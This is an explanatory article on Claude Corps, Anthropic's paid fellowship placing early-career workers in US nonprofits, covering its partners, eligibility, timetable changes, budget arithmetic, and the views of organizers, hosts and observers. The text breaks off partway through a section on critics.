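# Claude Corps: Anthropic's national fellowship placing early-career workers in nonprofits

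## What Claude Corps is and how it began

Claude Corps is a paid, year-long fellowship in the United States that places people at the start of their careers in nonprofits, where they help the staff use artificial intelligence (AI). Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, announced it on 11 June 2026 and committed an initial $150 million. The plan is for 1,000 fellows, each on a salary of $85,000, to work at 400 or more nonprofits, which the organizers call hosts.

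Anthropic, based in San Francisco, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for businesses that mean to balance financial goals against social ones. It sells its Claude family of AI models by subscription and through an API, which lets customers build the models into their own software. In *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*, written for the Associated Press, Gamboa (2026) reported that the company was valued at $965 billion and had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. By early November, Anthropic had also announced a public filing.

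Anthropic acknowledges that some of its work for nonprofits is both charity and business. Its October post *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists discounts on Claude for nonprofits among the activities with both a public benefit and "for-profit value". Every Claude Corps host must hold one of those discounted subscriptions, Claude for Nonprofits.

The launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps*, has two goals in it. Hosts should come away with tools and systems they can use, and fellows with AI skills that serve them in later jobs. Anthropic's reasoning is that AI may bring heavy disruption along with its benefits, and that the companies building it ought to invest directly in the workers who absorb the change. (It released a policy framework on AI and work alongside the program.)

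Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, told Gamboa that the company would evaluate Claude Corps after its first year to see whether it should continue and expand. Anthropic sounds more certain in its launch post, though it also makes its larger plan conditional. It wants to go far beyond 1,000 fellows, release some of the program's core technology for others to reuse, and build a model that other countries could copy.

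The commitment comes to $150,000 for each of the 1,000 fellows, including $85,000 in salary. Each host also gets a one-time $10,000 grant, or about $4 million across 400 hosts. That leaves roughly $61 million for benefits, training, relocation, travel, staff and other costs. Anthropic gave no breakdown in the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to mentoring or evaluation, for example.

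### The three organizations

Anthropic pays for the program, leads its overall strategy and supplies the expertise on Claude. CodePath is the fellows' employer of record, which means it legally employs and pays them while another organization directs their daily work.

CodePath is a nonprofit that Michael Ellison, Tim Lee and Nathan Esquenazi started in 2017 to teach programming to college students, especially those who are from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college. Ellison, its chief executive, writes in his launch post, *Introducing Claude Corps*, that it began with 15 students in a classroom. By June 2026 it had more than 40,000 alumni. Ellison puts the share of students from households earning under $50,000 a year at 40 percent. *Claude Corps*, CodePath's page for applicants, gives the figure as 70 percent "from low-income backgrounds" but doesn't define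 low income.

CodePath recruits, screens, trains and employs every Claude Corps fellow, while Anthropic controls the funding. CodePath also describes itself as the program's architect and joint designer of its strategy, a bigger role than Anthropic describes. The difference may only reflect how each organization writes its own publicity.

The job is a stretch for CodePath, and Ellison presents it as one. CodePath's record is with college students who study computing, but Claude Corps fellows need neither a degree nor coding experience. Ellison argues that, because of AI, an early-career person with the right training can now deliver what used to take a senior engineering team. He offers no evidence for this strong claim in the post, and CodePath's past results don't settle it, because they come from people who had already chosen to study programming.

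Social Finance, the third organization, is a nonprofit and a registered investment adviser. Over fifteen years it has arranged, by its own count, more than $500 million for social programs from government, philanthropy and business, and it manages a $100 million Google-backed fund for job training. For Claude Corps, it manages the philanthropic capital, which includes paying out the $10,000 grants, and leads the assessment of results. It will also help the program expand through "philanthropic and public channels", meaning it will seek other donors and government money. Anthropic has promised full sponsorship only for the first year.

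So Social Finance is responsible for both evaluating whether Claude Corps works and raising the money to expand it. This need not undermine the evaluation, since Social Finance's whole business depends on funders trusting its measurements, but a good result would be more convincing if someone not responsible for raising that money had checked it.

According to Anthropic's *Prospective Hosts*, a list of questions and answers for nonprofits, each host signs three agreements. The agreement with Anthropic covers participation and Claude licenses, the one with CodePath covers employment and supervision, and the one with Social Finance covers the grant.

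### The earlier partnership with CodePath

Anthropic and CodePath had been working together for some months before June. In the fall of 2025, more than 100 CodePath students tried out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by using it to contribute to open-source projects such as GitLab, a platform for managing code. When it announced the partnership on 13 February, Anthropic (2026) said the students had called the experience valuable and challenging.

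Under that February agreement, CodePath would make Claude and Claude Code the main tools in its teaching and career support. More than 20,000 students would be able to use them, at historically Black institutions, state universities and community colleges. One course was already under way, a redesigned introduction to AI that Howard University had announced in January and developed with CodePath and the Thurgood Marshall College Fund. Howard was the first university to offer CodePath's applied AI curriculum for academic credit.

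The two organizations also agreed to do research together, and this part of the agreement leads most directly to Claude Corps. CodePath's *Building in Public* introduces the Knowledge Network, a group they set up to share findings with colleges, funders and training organizations. Its first two questions are whether computer science students build durable skills when AI tools are part of the course, and whether their use of AI predicts how well they perform without it. Ellison has since expanded the network's role. He says it will publish what the partners learn from Claude Corps, cohort by cohort, including what it takes to bring AI into an institution that has never had it.

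The fellowship therefore grew out of an arrangement to teach young people to build software with Claude. Placing them in nonprofits was new, and neither the pilot nor the Howard course had tested it.

### The first hosts

Anthropic named nine hosts in its announcement. They include the Montgomery County Food Bank in Conroe, Texas, which supplies more than 100 local pantries and partner agencies north of Houston; the Reef Environmental Education Foundation in Key Largo, Florida, which surveys reefs to protect them; and the YMCA of Greater Charlotte in North Carolina, which serves nearly 300,000 people a year. Two others (Team Red, White & Blue and SoundOff) work with veterans or serving military members. Braven, in Chicago, teaches first-generation and lower-income students how to get a first job.

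By 13 June, Anthropic's *Claude Corps*, the program's home page, listed 19 hosts from 13 states and Washington, DC. Some are large national or international organizations, such as Goodwill Industries International and the International Rescue Committee. Others are small and specialized, such as MyFriendBen in Denver, which works on access to public benefits. The Grand Rapids Art Museum is also a host.

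These early partners are more technical than the typical nonprofit, at least as described by Social Finance, which calls the sector "often among the last to adopt new technology". Code for America and Code the Dream are more or less software developers. SoundOff, which connects service members with counselors anonymously, told Anthropic that it had invested in AI since the current kind of model first appeared. Early partners in any program tend to be keen and well prepared, so their results may be a poor guide to how the several hundred later hosts will fare.

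It is also unclear how many of the 19 organizations on the June list received fellows in the first cohort. Braven said it was joining the "inaugural cohort", but most of the others did not mention timing. Anthropic says most hosts have two fellows, so a first cohort of 100 would need about fifty hosts, well over twice the number on the list.

### The timetable and its changes

The fellows start in three groups, or cohorts, each much larger than the last. Anthropic has moved the second one.

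| Cohort | Fellows | Start, as of June 2026 | Start, as of late November 2026 | End of the twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 | 19 October 2026 | 19 October 2026 | October 2027 |
| 2 | 300 | January 2027 | 8 March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 3 | 600 | August 2027 | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Anthropic's original announcement in June gave a January date for Cohort 2, which the trade press repeated, for instance in The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge*. Anthropic was still giving hosts the January date on 10 September. By 22 November, *Prospective Fellows*, Anthropic's set of answers for applicants, listed 8 March 2027 instead. Anthropic also changed January to March in the June announcement, without noting the revision or giving a reason.

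The change means a longer wait for some nonprofits, because Anthropic had told hosts that it would automatically consider them for Cohort 2 if it could not place them in Cohort 1. But it gives the organizers about four months between the first fellows' arrival at their hosts and the start of a cohort three times the size, instead of less than three months under the January plan.

The organizers probably made an earlier change too, pushing the first start date back three weeks from late September shortly before the launch and missing some mentions of the old date. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Corps Host Organization Application*, a worksheet for nonprofits preparing to apply, gave the date as 19 October in its introduction but 28 September in the boxes where applicants chose a cohort. The September answers for hosts also contain a stray mention of "the September cohort".

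All 1,000 fellows will have started before anyone has completed a full year. Cohort 3, with 600 fellows, starts in August 2027, and the first 100 fellows do not finish until that October. Applications for Cohort 3 close on 31 January 2027, according to CodePath, before Cohort 2 has begun. The organizers can use monthly surveys from hosts to adjust training or matching as they go. But the evaluation that Amodei described can only inform decisions about what follows the first 1,000 fellows, unless Anthropic delays the third cohort or makes it smaller.

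The dates are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June 2026 promise that at least 400 nonprofits would host fellows "over the next 12 months". Only the first two cohorts, 400 people in total, will have started by June 2027. Reaching 400 hosts by then would mean placing one fellow at each, and Anthropic recommends at least two. The promise is easier to meet if the twelve months run from October, when the first fellows begin, and Social Finance's *Claude Corps*, a short project page, has the total reaching 1,000 fellows in "the program's first year".

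### Cohort 1 since October

If the published schedule held, the first fellows were about three weeks into their jobs at the start of December. Applications closed on 17 July, and Anthropic was to notify the chosen hosts in late August. The fellowship was to open on 19 October with two weeks of online training. All the fellows and a representative of each host were then to attend Basecamp, a training week in San Francisco, in the week of 2 November. Placements were to begin straight afterwards.

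The organizers' public pages do not show whether all of this went to plan. On 22 November, nearly three weeks after Basecamp was due to start, Anthropic's answers for applicants still gave only a schedule for Cohort 1. They did not include the number of applicants, who the fellows were, which hosts received them, or whether the San Francisco week took place. CodePath's page, which was recruiting for Cohort 3 on 23 November, had none of this information either. The 3 December version of the June announcement has a new date for Cohort 2 but no news of Cohort 1.

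Two signs suggest that the first round went ahead, though neither confirms it. Anthropic invites people it did not select for an earlier cohort to apply again, so it has presumably turned some applicants away, and it uses the present tense when it writes of hosts having two fellows each. The lack of news doesn't suggest trouble, since a program three weeks into its placements has little to report beyond names and numbers. But without the number of applicants, for example, outsiders can't tell how selective the first round was, which affects how to interpret what its fellows go on to do.

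## How a fellowship works, from application to the end of the year

Applicants to Claude Corps start with two online courses, and successful applicants spend twelve months on the staff of a nonprofit. The organizers have changed the entry rules since June 2026. For Cohort 3, which was open to applicants in late November, some rules are looser than the original ones and others are stricter.

### Who can apply

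Applicants must be 18 by the day the cohort starts, already use AI tools in daily life, be willing to move, and be authorized to work in the United States without an employer's sponsorship. They don't need a degree. Ellison told Gamboa that the organizers were trying to be "extremely accessible" and wanted the first fellows to represent a broad section of the country.

Anthropic has relaxed its rule on work experience. In June, it told hosts that fellows would have less than two years of full-time work experience, and CodePath's original job posting, *Claude Corps Fellow*, had a similar limit. By 22 November, Anthropic was telling applicants, "We don't set a limit on years of experience." It now seeks people finishing a degree or trade program who haven't yet had a full-time job, people leaving the military for a first civilian career, and people in a first full-time job who want to move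 into mission-driven work. Anthropic's launch post still had the two-year limit on 3 December.

Veterans probably gain most from the new wording. A first enlistment usually lasts longer than two years, so the June rule, read literally, would have excluded many of the people Anthropic now names as good candidates. Someone five years into a first job can now apply too. But a description is vaguer than a number, so someone with four years' experience across two jobs can't tell whether they qualify. Anthropic advises anyone unsure to apply anyway.

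Other requirements have become stricter. CodePath now requires every applicant to show something they have built that other people used, such as a website, an automation or a dashboard, and to have some community or nonprofit experience, paid or unpaid. The June posting listed both only as signs that a person might be a good fit. In its own answers for applicants, Anthropic says it's fine never to have written code and doesn't mention the building requirement. Applicants can meet that requirement without writing code, because AI tools let them make a simple app. But someone who has read only Anthropic's answers might not learn that they need a project until they reach the application form.

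Cabili (2026) wrote that the program "sets a low bar for entry" in *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits*, an article for the business site Quartz. That fairly described the formal rules in June, but it fits Cohort 3 less well.

The rule on work permission excludes many recent international graduates of American universities. A fellow's authorization must last the full twelve months and must not depend on an employer. Anthropic also excludes any authorization tied to an F-1 student visa, including Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets international students work for a time after they graduate, as well as TN status, for professionals from Canada and Mexico, and H-1B1 status, for those from Chile and Singapore. An international student who saw only CodePath's shorter version of the rule could easily miss the OPT exclusion, since ordinary OPT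 doesn't require an employer sponsor.

CodePath and Anthropic give current students slightly different guidance. CodePath welcomes them as long as the fellowship wouldn't make them pause their studies. Anthropic advises against applying if they plan to be in a full-time program during the fellowship, even an online one, because it doesn't want to draw anyone away from college or put a scholarship at risk. In practice, both policies favor students who will finish before the fellowship begins. Someone graduating in May 2027 could start that August, while a student with another year left would have to wait for a fourth cohort, if there is one.

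### From the form to the final interviews

Applicants first take two free Anthropic courses, AI Fluency and Claude 101, and upload their certificates with the form. CodePath estimates that the two courses take about 6.5 hours in total. AI fluency here means the ability to use AI tools well and to judge when their output needs checking. Anthropic says the courses also help the program see how applicants write prompts and how they respond when the first answer isn't quite right.

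The application form covers background and experience, with optional demographic questions, and includes two short written answers. For Cohort 3, CodePath wants applicants to describe something they did for their community without being asked, and a time they used AI to get something real done. Anthropic instead lists an impact on the community and a lesson from a mistake or setback. CodePath's version is probably the safer guide because CodePath runs recruitment and wrote its page for this cohort.

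Applicants can also find two different deadlines on CodePath's website. In late November, the fellowship page listed 31 January 2027. By 3 December, the banner on the home page, *AI-Native Applied Engineering Courses & Career Acceleration*, listed 28 February. CodePath may have extended the deadline and updated only one page. The selectors review applications as they arrive, so there is little to gain from waiting.

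Applicants who get past the form receive a take-home assessment, a set of realistic tasks that they complete using AI tools. Some of the tasks are technical. Applicants need a Claude account, and Anthropic recommends creating it with a personal email address because some universities block school accounts from signing up. Anthropic expects the skill of a regular user, not an expert. A fellow should be able to use AI for tasks such as researching an unfamiliar question, improving a draft or getting help with code, and should notice when a response needs checking.

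The next step is a 25-minute video call with a recruiter. The final round is two back-to-back 20-minute video interviews. In one, the applicant works through a workplace scenario, and in the other, they discuss their background and why the work matters to them. Anthropic and CodePath staff conduct all the conversations, and applicants don't need to study anything technical.

The three conversations total 65 minutes, which isn't long for a job that pays $85,000 and demands a good deal of independence. Anthropic presumably judges AI skills mostly by the take-home, since it is the main stage at which applicants complete set tasks. Anthropic names five qualities it looks for but doesn't say how much each one counts: comfort with AI tools, quick learning, clear communication, self-direction and a demonstrated drive to work on social problems.

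Applicants who have never programmed are eligible under the formal rules, but they may compete against people who have already built AI products. In its June posting, CodePath listed extras that strong candidates might have, including experience with agent frameworks, which are software kits for building AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

### How fellows and hosts find each other

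The organizers choose the fellows before matching them with hosts. Each fellow interviews with two or three hosts, and each host meets two or three finalists for every position. Both sides then rank their preferences, and the organizers make matches based on those rankings, how well the fellow suits the project, and distance. Fellows with deeper technical backgrounds go to more technical projects. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens when the rankings conflict, or whether a fellow can turn down a match and stay in the program.

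Applicants therefore go through the whole selection process without knowing where they would live. They can say which regions they prefer, and the organizers try to place people near home, but everyone has to be open to moving. Fellows who move get a one-time stipend toward costs such as a truck rental, flights, a security deposit and the first month's rent. After that they pay their own rent. In June, CodePath offered relocation help only for placements more than 100 miles away. Anthropic now offers it for any placement outside the fellow's "current area", a term it hasn't defined. Neither organization has said how much the stipend is.

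The published salary is $85,000 wherever the host is. A fellow at the food bank in Conroe, Texas, will probably have more left after rent than one in Washington, DC, and the stipend doesn't offset that difference after the first month.

Anthropic designed Claude Corps as an in-person program, and for Cohort 1 it accepted only hosts with an office where fellows could spend regular time with colleagues. Fellows come in as often as the host's staff do, for example three days a week. Fully remote nonprofits can host fellows from 2027, so Cohorts 2 and 3 will also include some remote placements, but applicants can't count on getting one.

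Every fellow must also complete a background check before placement. Hosts that work with vulnerable people can tell the organizers in advance about any further screening they require.

### Training and the working week

Fellows start with Foundations, two weeks of online training done mostly at their own pace. They set up their accounts and take Anthropic's courses on Claude, Claude Code and related tools. Next is Basecamp, an in-person week that covers Claude, professional skills and how to work with a host's staff. In June, Anthropic told hosts that fellows would learn to design prompts, build software with Claude through the API, and run an evaluation (a structured test of how well an AI tool does its job) before they arrived.

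Evaluation may be the most important of these skills for a nonprofit. If an AI tool recommends the wrong job-training program to a client, the client may never find out. A fellow who can build such a tool in a few weeks needs to know how often it makes that mistake. A short introduction to evaluation is unlikely to teach them enough to measure this. Fellows can get help with evaluation design throughout the year.

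Once at the host, a fellow spends about five hours a week on structured training and professional development. Anthropic treats these hours as part of the job, and supervisors know to keep them free. Fellows also meet weekly with a CodePath mentor and a small group of other fellows. Five hours a week for the remaining 49 weeks would be 245 hours, or about six full-time weeks. With the three opening weeks, training takes roughly nine weeks, leaving the host at most about 43 weeks of project work from each fellow, before subtracting holidays and leave.

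CodePath described in the June posting how fellows spend the rest of their time. They first talk to staff to find out what the organization needs, then define a project and build it. Some projects will be ambitious, and others will be "a dashboard or a tracker that just needs to exist". Fellows also train their colleagues, aiming to make three or four of them the people others go to with questions about AI. CodePath expects fellows to say so when a project isn't worth building.

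Anthropic has given hosts a few examples of suitable projects. A job-training nonprofit could build a tool that helps its case managers match clients to programs faster. A housing organization could use Claude to summarize inspection reports, and a legal aid clinic could test a system that directs callers according to their problem. All three involve sensitive information about clients or their homes, and the host decides how much of it the fellow can see. Anthropic suggests that supervisors give fellows more access as trust grows.

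CodePath pays the $85,000 salary in twice-monthly installments of about $3,540 before tax. Fellows also get medical, dental and vision insurance, a 401(k) retirement plan, paid holidays and flexible time off. The fellowship is full-time, and fellows can't take outside work that conflicts with their duties, creates a conflict of interest or affects their performance.

### What a host takes on

Under the rules Anthropic published in June, prospective hosts start by filling out a form that takes about 30 minutes. A host must be a Claude for Nonprofits customer and a nonprofit with 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for most American charities. CodePath's job posting also mentioned government agencies as places where fellows would work, but an ordinary agency doesn't have 501(c)(3) status.

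Each organization that applies names a sponsor, a senior leader who champions the fellowship internally, and a supervisor, who manages the fellow day to day. In its worksheet for the application form, Anthropic allows one person to do both jobs at a small organization but prefers two. It asks how many people the supervisor already manages, whether the organization has hosted interns or members of AmeriCorps (the US national service program), and how the staff use AI now. Applicants also describe one or two problems a fellow could work on, but they don't need a finished plan.

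The smallest size category on the form is two to ten employees. At a nonprofit with five staff, two fellows would make up more than a quarter of the people in the office, and the director could well be both sponsor and supervisor. Hosting is a much bigger undertaking for an organization like that than for Goodwill Industries International.

When choosing among nonprofits that apply to host fellows, Anthropic looks above all for enthusiasm. It also wants a range of regions and fields, a clear role for the fellow, and eagerness to use AI. Each host can take up to four fellows. Anthropic recommends at least two, saying that fellows learn faster and stay motivated when they have a peer.

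Before the fellowship begins, selected hosts go through what Anthropic calls project discovery, in which they work with its staff to define the first project and agree on what a good outcome would look like. They have to turn a complaint such as "intake takes too long" into something that one or two people can build, with identifiable users. The plan can change later, and Anthropic expects some of the most valuable projects to emerge months into the year, once the fellow knows the organization and the host's staff have seen what AI can do.

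Hosts also take on a fair amount of routine work:

- The supervisor meets the fellow every week and gives regular feedback.
- The host supplies a laptop, an email address, and access to the data and systems the fellow needs.
- It sends CodePath time sheets every two weeks and fills in a short survey every month.
- A representative joins online meetings with other hosts each quarter and attends two week-long gatherings during the year, with travel and lodging covered.

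Hosting a fellow isn't free, even though Anthropic describes the fellowship as "fully funded". The $10,000 grant is meant to help with the costs, but staff time alone could use it up. If a supervisor spends three hours a week on one fellow for 49 weeks and a colleague attends both gatherings, that comes to about 227 hours. At $45 an hour for pay and benefits, the nonprofit would spend a little over $10,000, not counting equipment such as a laptop. These hours and rates are only an illustration, and a host may well find the exchange worthwhile, since it gets a full-time worker whose salary it doesn't pay.

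Hosts promise on the application form to take part for the full twelve months. They receive their three agreements only after Anthropic has selected them.

### Who decides what, and what happens when a placement fails

With CodePath as employer and the host as day-to-day manager, the main decisions divide as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Who becomes a fellow | Anthropic and CodePath |
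| Which nonprofits become hosts | Anthropic |
| Which fellow goes to which host | The organizers, after both sides rank their preferences |
| What the fellow works on | The host, with help from Anthropic on the first project |
| What data and systems the fellow can use | The host |
| Matters of performance, conduct and ending a placement | CodePath |
| Whether to offer the fellow a job afterwards | The host |

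A supervisor can change a fellow's project or ask for better work, as with other staff, but can't dismiss the fellow from the program. Complaints about performance or conduct go to CodePath, which Anthropic says makes the final decisions on employment matters. Fellows have some influence through the matching process and their daily work, where CodePath wants them to help define the projects, but they don't make the final decision on any item in the table.

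If a placement goes badly, the fellow should tell their CodePath mentor, and the host should contact CodePath. CodePath then talks to both sides and looks for a solution. In its June answers, Anthropic said this could mean finding a new fellow for the host and a new host for the fellow.

This arrangement could protect fellows in a way an ordinary first job doesn't, because someone who falls out with a supervisor might move to another organization and keep the same employer and salary. But Anthropic doesn't guarantee such a move, and its answers don't cover how long a new match might take, whether CodePath would keep paying a fellow between hosts, or what would happen if no other host wanted them. Fellows may also find it awkward to speak frankly to a mentor from the organization that can end their employment.

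A fellow who moved to a new host in the eighth month would have only about four months to learn how the organization works and build something for it. The original host might be left with a half-finished tool that nobody else understood. Having two fellows would help if both had worked on the same project.

### Ownership and the end of the year

Everything a fellow creates during the year, including code, belongs to the host. The agreements need to state this because, under US copyright law, employers normally own the work their employees produce as part of their jobs, and the fellows' employer is CodePath. Anthropic told hosts in June that a memorandum of understanding would put their ownership in writing. A host may also ask its fellows to sign an agreement on confidentiality and intellectual property.

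Anthropic promises fellows a portfolio of finished projects, but their duty of confidentiality continues after the fellowship ends, which limits what they can do with that work. A fellow who built a tool around clients' case files, for example, might be able to describe it to a future employer but not show it. Fellows who are counting on the portfolio would do well to ask their host early what they can share.

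The job ends after twelve months and doesn't become a permanent one at CodePath, though fellows can apply for openings there. They leave with a reference from CodePath and some help with their next step. Anthropic encourages hosts that can afford it to hire their fellows directly, but doesn't require it.

After the fellow leaves, the host keeps the tools and a written handoff plan, and has to maintain everything itself. Preparing the host for this is part of the fellow's job. In its June posting, CodePath told fellows to sit with the person taking over, watch them break the tool, and write instructions for running it. It also said that fellows would leave with a project "still running six months after you leave". That is harder than finishing a tool within the year, and it won't be clear whether the first fellows have done it until about April 2028.

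### Where the money goes

The figures below are a rough calculation from the published amounts, not Anthropic's own budget. They add the Claude credits to the salaries and grants, and assume that the initial $150 million covers all 1,000 fellows, that there are exactly 400 hosts, and that every fellow uses their full Claude credits.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows' salaries | 1,000 × $85,000 | $85 million |
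| Grants to hosts | 400 × $10,000 | $4 million |
| Claude licenses and API credits | 1,000 × $2,500 | $2.5 million |
| Benefits, training, travel, relocation and administration | what remains | $58.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$150 million** |

The credits may not belong in this sum. Gamboa reported that Anthropic's commitment included them, along with the salaries and grants, but if Anthropic counts them separately, the remainder is $61 million. The credits are for Anthropic's own product, so $2,500 in credits probably costs it less than $2,500. The number of hosts makes even less difference, since having 500 hosts with two fellows each would raise the cost of the grants from $4 million to $5 million.

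The remaining $58.5 million works out to $58,500 per fellow. Part of it must cover the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, which is 7.65 percent of salary, or about $6,500 per fellow. If those taxes and the benefits together cost a quarter of salary, which is only an assumption, they would total about $21 million. That would leave about $37 million, or $37,000 per fellow, for training, mentors, relocation, travel to the two gatherings, administration and Social Finance's evaluation. That looks like a comfortable amount for a program of this kind.

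The $10,000 grant goes to the host organization. In its June answers, Anthropic stated that the grant was "per host organization, not per fellow". Cabili wrote that each fellow would receive the $10,000 on top of their salary, and an update to the article on 3 July did not correct the mistake.

The grant doesn't grow with the number of fellows, so a host with one fellow has much more grant money per fellow than a host with four.

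| Fellows at the host | Salaries | Grant | Credits, at most | Total | Grant per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $85,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $97,500 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $170,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $185,000 | $5,000 |
| 4 | $340,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $360,000 | $2,500 |

StriveTogether, a Cincinnati nonprofit that works to improve young people's economic prospects, is one of the hosts with two fellows. Its chief executive, Jennifer Blatz, told Gamboa she hoped the fellows would help standardize the use of AI across a network that spans 27 states. Under the published terms, StriveTogether would receive support worth up to $185,000, plus the fellows' benefits and training. Only $10,000 of that would be cash the organization could spend. CodePath pays the salaries directly to the fellows, and the credits can be used only for Claude.

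The credits come to a little over $200 a month for each fellow. In its launch post, Anthropic promised "an expansive Claude token budget" (tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use). $200 a month may well be plenty for one person's drafting and research. A tool that handles every call to a busy legal aid clinic could use it up much faster, and Anthropic hasn't said who pays if the credits run out before the end of the year.

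## What its makers, its hosts and its critics say

Supporters of Claude Corps and several of its skeptics agree that nonprofits are short of people who can put AI to use. They disagree about whether Anthropic should supply those people, and on what terms. Most of them made their case around the launch, before any fellow had started work.

### The makers

Anthropic begins its case for the program by arguing that the companies building AI have a responsibility to invest in the workers it disrupts and to make sure its benefits are "fully realized and widely shared".

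"Fully realized" is a higher standard than making a good product and selling it cheaply. A food bank with a discounted Claude subscription gets little out of it if nobody there has the time or skill to set anything up. On the program's home page, Anthropic writes that the organizations communities count on deserve AI's full potential but sometimes lack the resources to reach it. It also describes young people "wondering where they fit in a changing economy". The fellowship is meant to help both groups with one salary, which gives a young worker a first year of work with training and a nonprofit an extra member of staff.

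Anthropic makes fellows a fairly modest promise. It calls the year an "on-ramp" and doesn't guarantee a job afterward. Fellows should leave with hands-on experience, at least one project they owned from start to finish, and contacts at their host and in their cohort. Anthropic hopes this will help them into whatever they choose next, whether a nonprofit, a government agency, a company, further study or a business of their own. That hope depends on employers valuing a year spent making AI useful in an ordinary organization, even when the applicant has no degree.

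Daniela Amodei's remarks to Gamboa amount to a case for trusting a company with this. She said that philanthropy is part of how the founders think Anthropic should be run, and all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. She expects the company to make some choices that seem to conflict with its commercial interests, and to be open about them. She also said that its research teams are separate from its business teams, and that the researchers sometimes report that "AI is doing bad things". Two episodes in Gamboa's article fit her description. Anthropic had just urged AI companies to agree on a way to pause development if humans risked losing control of the technology, and it had fought publicly with the Trump administration after refusing to give the US military unrestricted use of its models.

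Amodei doesn't present Claude Corps as a complete answer to job losses. She describes it as a good idea that might "take root", and hopes others will build on it, "whether that's public or private". The day before the launch, Anthropic separately pledged $200 million toward an economic framework for workers displaced by AI, starting with research into the problems AI creates.

Michael Ellison bases his argument about ability partly on his own life. He was in and out of homelessness between the ages of five and twelve, and he credits technology and entrepreneurship with changing his course. He and his co-founders started CodePath on the belief that millions of young people from similar backgrounds could do important technical work, and that colleges weren't set up to prepare them for it. Ellison says the results support this. By his figures, CodePath's students earn 20 percent more on graduation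 than the typical computer science graduate and are eight times more likely to work at the most competitive engineering organizations, though he doesn't name the comparison group for the second figure.

He claims that a trained beginner can now do a senior team's work, which would extend this opportunity to people who never studied programming. He says AI "collapses the floor", meaning, roughly, that a person needs to know much less than before to make something useful.

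Claude Corps could succeed even if Ellison's claim about senior teams is too strong. Many of the projects will be small, such as a tracker that saves a caseworker from retyping the same names into three spreadsheets, and a fellow only has to be good enough to build those. Without a fellow, a nonprofit that could never afford an engineer would usually have nobody to build them, let alone a senior team.

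Ellison thinks these beginners should work in nonprofits, governments and schools, which he calls "traditional late adopters" that serve most Americans. To help these institutions adopt AI, he wants to put "humans into the organizations". By that reasoning, a discount or an online course isn't enough, because someone has to sit with the staff and find out what they need. He told Gamboa that he had long thought about redesigning AmeriCorps, which the Trump administration cut deeply in 2025, to take account of AI. He adds that CodePath isn't abandoning its college students, and that Claude Corps builds on its work with them.

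Social Finance is more interested in what comes after the first 1,000 fellows. It argues that who will gain or lose from AI is still undecided, and that people have limited time to influence the outcome. It expects Claude Corps to give workers durable skills and nonprofits technical help they can't afford. It also calls the program a "proof of concept" for everyone else. If it works, others could adapt the blueprint "with other tools, other technologies, other moments of disruption".

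This argument hardly depends on Claude. Another funder would copy the division of labor among the partners and hosts, and a state government could in principle run the same scheme with a rival company's model. Ellison takes a similar view when he calls the playbook "built to be borrowed" and promises to publish findings after each cohort. Even a failed placement would have some value if the partners published what went wrong.

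### The hosts

Anthropic published statements from 16 early hosts with its announcement. The statements are warm, as expected, but specific enough to show that the hosts want quite different things.

StriveTogether supports local partnerships in 70 communities and wants to spot what works in one so that the others can use it. This requires constantly tracking and comparing data, which it expects to do with a fellow at a pace "unimaginable in the past". Jennifer Blatz told Gamboa that its staff already use AI to analyze some of their program data, so the fellows would extend existing work.

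In *Anthropic launches $150mn Claude Corps fellowship to place AI-trained workers*, Lake (2026) quotes Scott Burns, president and chief executive of the Montgomery County Food Bank, as saying, "Hunger doesn't wait, and neither can innovation." Burns wants help understanding donors, making faster decisions for families and forecasting distribution, which could mean less food sitting in the wrong place.

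MyFriendBen, a small team that helps people find public benefits, hopes its fellow will leave it with lasting skills and workflows, "not just a one-time fix". It also hopes the program will draw talented young people toward nonprofit work.

Like the other hosts, Braven wants to build its capacity. Because its purpose is to get students into good first jobs, it also wants to teach them about AI and influence how colleges and employers approach entry-level work. If AI changes what those jobs involve, Braven has to change what it teaches. Year Up United, which also prepares people for work, describes AI as both a skill for workers and a capability for organizations.

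SoundOff is the most open about money, saying that philanthropic funds are finite and that it wants to develop software faster while "holding costs flat".

The hosts agree that they face more demand than their budgets can meet and that they have ideas for using AI but lack the staff to carry them out. They argue that a full-time worker whose salary someone else pays would fill that gap, and that staff could then spend the hours they save on work that only people can do.

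Blatz wants both her network and the people it supports to understand that AI is "a tool – not the whole strategy". Building trust and getting a community to work together is, she said, "a deeply human part of the work", and it will still be needed when her staff use AI. By her standard, the fellows would have failed if StriveTogether ended the year with more dashboards but less time for its local partners, even if the dashboards worked well.

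Other hosts set similar limits on AI. RAINN, which supports survivors of sexual violence, says every hour spent on technical infrastructure is an hour away from survivors, and it wants AI to protect human connection instead of replacing it. Pacific Community Ventures, which supports small businesses, plans to have fellows improve its underwriting models, the tools lenders use to judge a loan's risk. It insists that any use of AI there needs "unshakeable ethical foundations", which is understandable because a faulty model could keep a shop owner from getting a loan.

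### Those who would accept with conditions

Some observers think nonprofits should accept the help, but only after looking closely at what comes with it. AI for Non Profits Network's newsletter *Weekly Briefing 06/16* briefly made this case five days after the launch, describing both the benefits and the drawbacks as real. The host gets a fully funded year of technical help from a trained fellow, but it also takes on someone who needs managing, a new workflow, and a year of "co-dependence" on one company's set of tools.

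Keosha Varela makes the case at greater length in Stanford Social Innovation Review. She writes about the many gifts from AI and technology companies, with Claude Corps as a leading example. Others include a $50 million commitment from OpenAI's foundation and training programs from Salesforce and Google.org. Nonprofits have lost funding, she writes, partly because USAID, the US foreign aid agency, closed, while the demands on them have grown. She calls the help on offer "incredible" and doesn't advise turning it down, but she wants nonprofits to answer three questions before they accept.

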